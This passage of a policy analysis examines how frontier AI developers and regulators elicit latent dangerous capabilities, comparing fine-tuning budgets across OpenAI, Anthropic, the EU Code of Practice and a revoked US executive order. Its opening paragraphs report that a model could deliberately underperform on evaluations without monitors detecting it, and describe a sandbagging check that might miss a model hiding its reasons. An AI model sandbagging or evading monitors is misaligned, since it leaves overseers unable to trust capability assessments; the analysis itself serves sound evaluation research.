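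By contrast, OpenAI's conclusions that Astra is below Critical in biology and below High in AI self-improvement rest on tests in which the model fell short, so under-elicitation could make them wrong. OpenAI also found that Astra could deliberately underperform on evaluations without its monitors detecting it. This finding came mainly from tests that instructed the model to evade the monitors, and OpenAI saw fewer violations of safety restrictions overall than in the previous model. But if monitoring can't reliably catch deliberate underperformance, fine-tuning on good demonstrations would be a useful second check.

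Anthropic also uses helpful-only versions. In the system card for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, Anthropic reports that such a version remained well below the ability needed to run an influence campaign on its own, while the ordinary model kept refusing. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic's description of a sandbagging check on that earlier model. Anthropic drew 1,000 transcripts at random from its dangerous-capability tests, and another Claude model graded them for refusals, deliberate inaccuracy and signs that the tested model had considered either. This check can catch a model that underperforms carelessly but might miss one that hides its reasons.

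Developers remove refusals but don't train on the dangerous task, and Wallace and colleagues partly explain why. They compared gpt-oss with a helpful-only o3 because the helpful-only model represented what an adversary could achieve by tricking the closed model into complying, or by splitting a harmful request into harmless parts. This test is sensible if users can only send prompts, but it doesn't cover someone who steals the weights or a customer of a fine-tuning service.

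Testing a helpful-only model may also miss an ability that the developer has deliberately left undeveloped. In a later post, *Claude Opus 5*, thezvi attributes that model's relative weakness in cyberattacks and biological threats partly to Anthropic's avoiding the relevant training. A helpful-only version of such a model would still be weak in those areas. Only task-specific fine-tuning would show whether the model needed a few examples or a few hundred thousand to gain the missing ability.

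### What company policies promise

By late 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published policies on severe risks, which the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) lists by version. METR, which tests AI models, includes full elicitation among the shared elements of such policies in its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. It describes full elicitation as an intention to evaluate models in a way that doesn't underestimate their full capabilities. Two developers could both claim to meet this aim after very different amounts of work.

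The *Claude 4.1 System Card* describes a rule from an earlier version of Anthropic's policy. Anthropic had to carry out a full assessment once a model was notably more capable than the last one fully assessed. A model counted as notably more capable if its effective compute had grown at least fourfold, as judged by automated tests, or if six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and other elicitation had accumulated.

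The second condition in effect limits how long a safety case remains valid, because a model may become more dangerous as people get better at using it. But the condition measures progress in elicitation in months, and in a month researchers may make no progress or find a method that needs a tenth of the data.

### The European Code of Practice

The EU has gone further in writing elicitation into its rules. The European Commission describes the safety and security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI as relevant only to the few companies that provide the most advanced models. The Code is voluntary, but those companies can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act, which is binding.

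*Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) requires companies that sign it to use elicitation methods that are at least state of the art and that minimise the risks of under-elicitation and of deception by the model. It gives fine-tuning as an example, along with prompting, tools and running time, so fine-tuning isn't compulsory in every case. But signatories must at least "match the model elicitation capabilities of misuse actors" in the scenarios they are assessing. They must also match how people are expected to use the model, including the software around it.

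Testing a model with open weights seems to require fine-tuning it, because any competent misuser could do the same. For a closed model, a developer could argue that prompting a helpful-only version is enough, unless the scenario gives the misuser a way to fine-tune the model.

The main weakness is that the developer chooses the scenarios. A developer who assumes a lone amateur with a laptop needs to do little elicitation to match that person's abilities, but matching a state laboratory may take thousands of demonstrations and a large computing budget. The Code doesn't specify how many examples or how much compute to use for elicitation.

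It is more precise about theft, requiring developers to plan for outside groups comparable to about ten experienced security professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. That definition applies to protecting a model's weights, not to elicitation. But a group that could steal the weights could presumably fine-tune them too, so it would be reasonable for developers to use a similar budget for their tests. This budget is of the same order as the seven-figure sum that OpenAI assumed for gpt-oss.

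The Code also says that testers should have access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only version, and enough computing power for long and repeated runs. For most risks, it suggests giving them at least 20 business days. That is enough time for many fine-tuning runs if the data already exist. But an expert who needs a day to write each demonstration could write only 20 in that time, which would leave none for training.

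Independent outsiders must normally test the model as well, unless the developer can't find qualified ones or the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed. To qualify for the second exemption, the model must score no higher than the older one on light-weight benchmarks, apart from negligible differences, and must not differ from it in any known way that could foreseeably increase the risk.

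A latent capability could go undetected under this exemption, because models with equal benchmark scores can need very different amounts of fine-tuning data to show the same capability. The second condition would help only if the developer knew about this difference, which it might not without fine-tuning both models. In addition to running the benchmarks, the developer could briefly fine-tune each model on the same data, which would take little compute.

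Some of this wording is spreading into company policies. METR (2025) published an outline for a safety framework, based partly on the Code, that calls for state-of-the-art elicitation and "appropriate safety margins". Its summary gives no figure for either.

### An American definition

In the United States, the definition of a powerful dual-use model in Executive Order 14110 of 2023 covered a model that "exhibits, or could be easily modified to exhibit" high performance at tasks that seriously threaten security or public health, as quoted in draft guidance from NIST, the federal standards agency. The phrase "could be easily modified to exhibit" comes close to describing a latent capability.

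The definition doesn't specify how much modification counts as easy. Restoring filtered knowledge to a protein model for $79 presumably counts, and training on 100,000 expert demonstrations presumably doesn't, but the range between them is wide. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so it no longer gives the definition legal force.

### Who states a budget?

The table lists what each document requires or reports about fine-tuning, and whether it gives an amount.

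| Document | Fine-tuning required or done | Budget stated |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's gpt-oss study, 2025 | Reinforcement learning to remove refusals and to improve biology and cybersecurity; a trial of supervised fine-tuning | Seven-figure dollar sum for the assumed attacker's compute; 264 cybersecurity challenges; no total number of examples |
| GPT-6 Astra system card, 2026 | Helpful-only version for Critical biology tests; no training on the tested tasks described | No number of examples or amount of training compute in the capability assessment |
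| Claude Opus 5 system card, 2026 | Helpful-only version for the influence-campaign test | None given with the result |
| Anthropic's earlier scaling policy | New assessment after enough progress in fine-tuning and other elicitation | Six months' progress, or four times the effective compute; no number of examples |
| EU Code of Practice, 2025 | Elicitation that matches relevant misusers, with fine-tuning as one example | At least 20 business days suggested for most tests; no number of examples or amount of compute |
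| Executive Order 14110, revoked | None in the definition, which covers models that are easy to modify | None |

Only OpenAI's gpt-oss study states what an attacker could spend on training. That figure is for a hypothetical attacker and doesn't show how much compute OpenAI used in its own test. An outside reviewer would need both numbers to judge whether the test used as much training as such an attacker could.

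Developers may also have to revise their assumptions about who can do fine-tuning. In one of OpenAI's tests, Astra gets an open model, one H100 processor, internet access and five hours to improve the model's score on a benchmark by any legitimate form of training. At $4 per hour, the processor would cost $20. The test measures progress towards AI that can improve itself, but the same skill would help someone who wanted to misuse a model and knew nothing about training. If agents become good at this, developers testing what a novice could elicit from a model will have to match what an agent could elicit.

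Government testers may be able to supply some of the missing figures. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on open and closed models, in some cases through privileged access to developers' fine-tuning services. The institute also has security experts work with a model to find the least human help it needs to complete a task. It proposes future work on methods to estimate the resources and expertise that different actors would need to match its own testers' performance. Developers and regulators could use such estimates to specify an amount instead of "state of the art".
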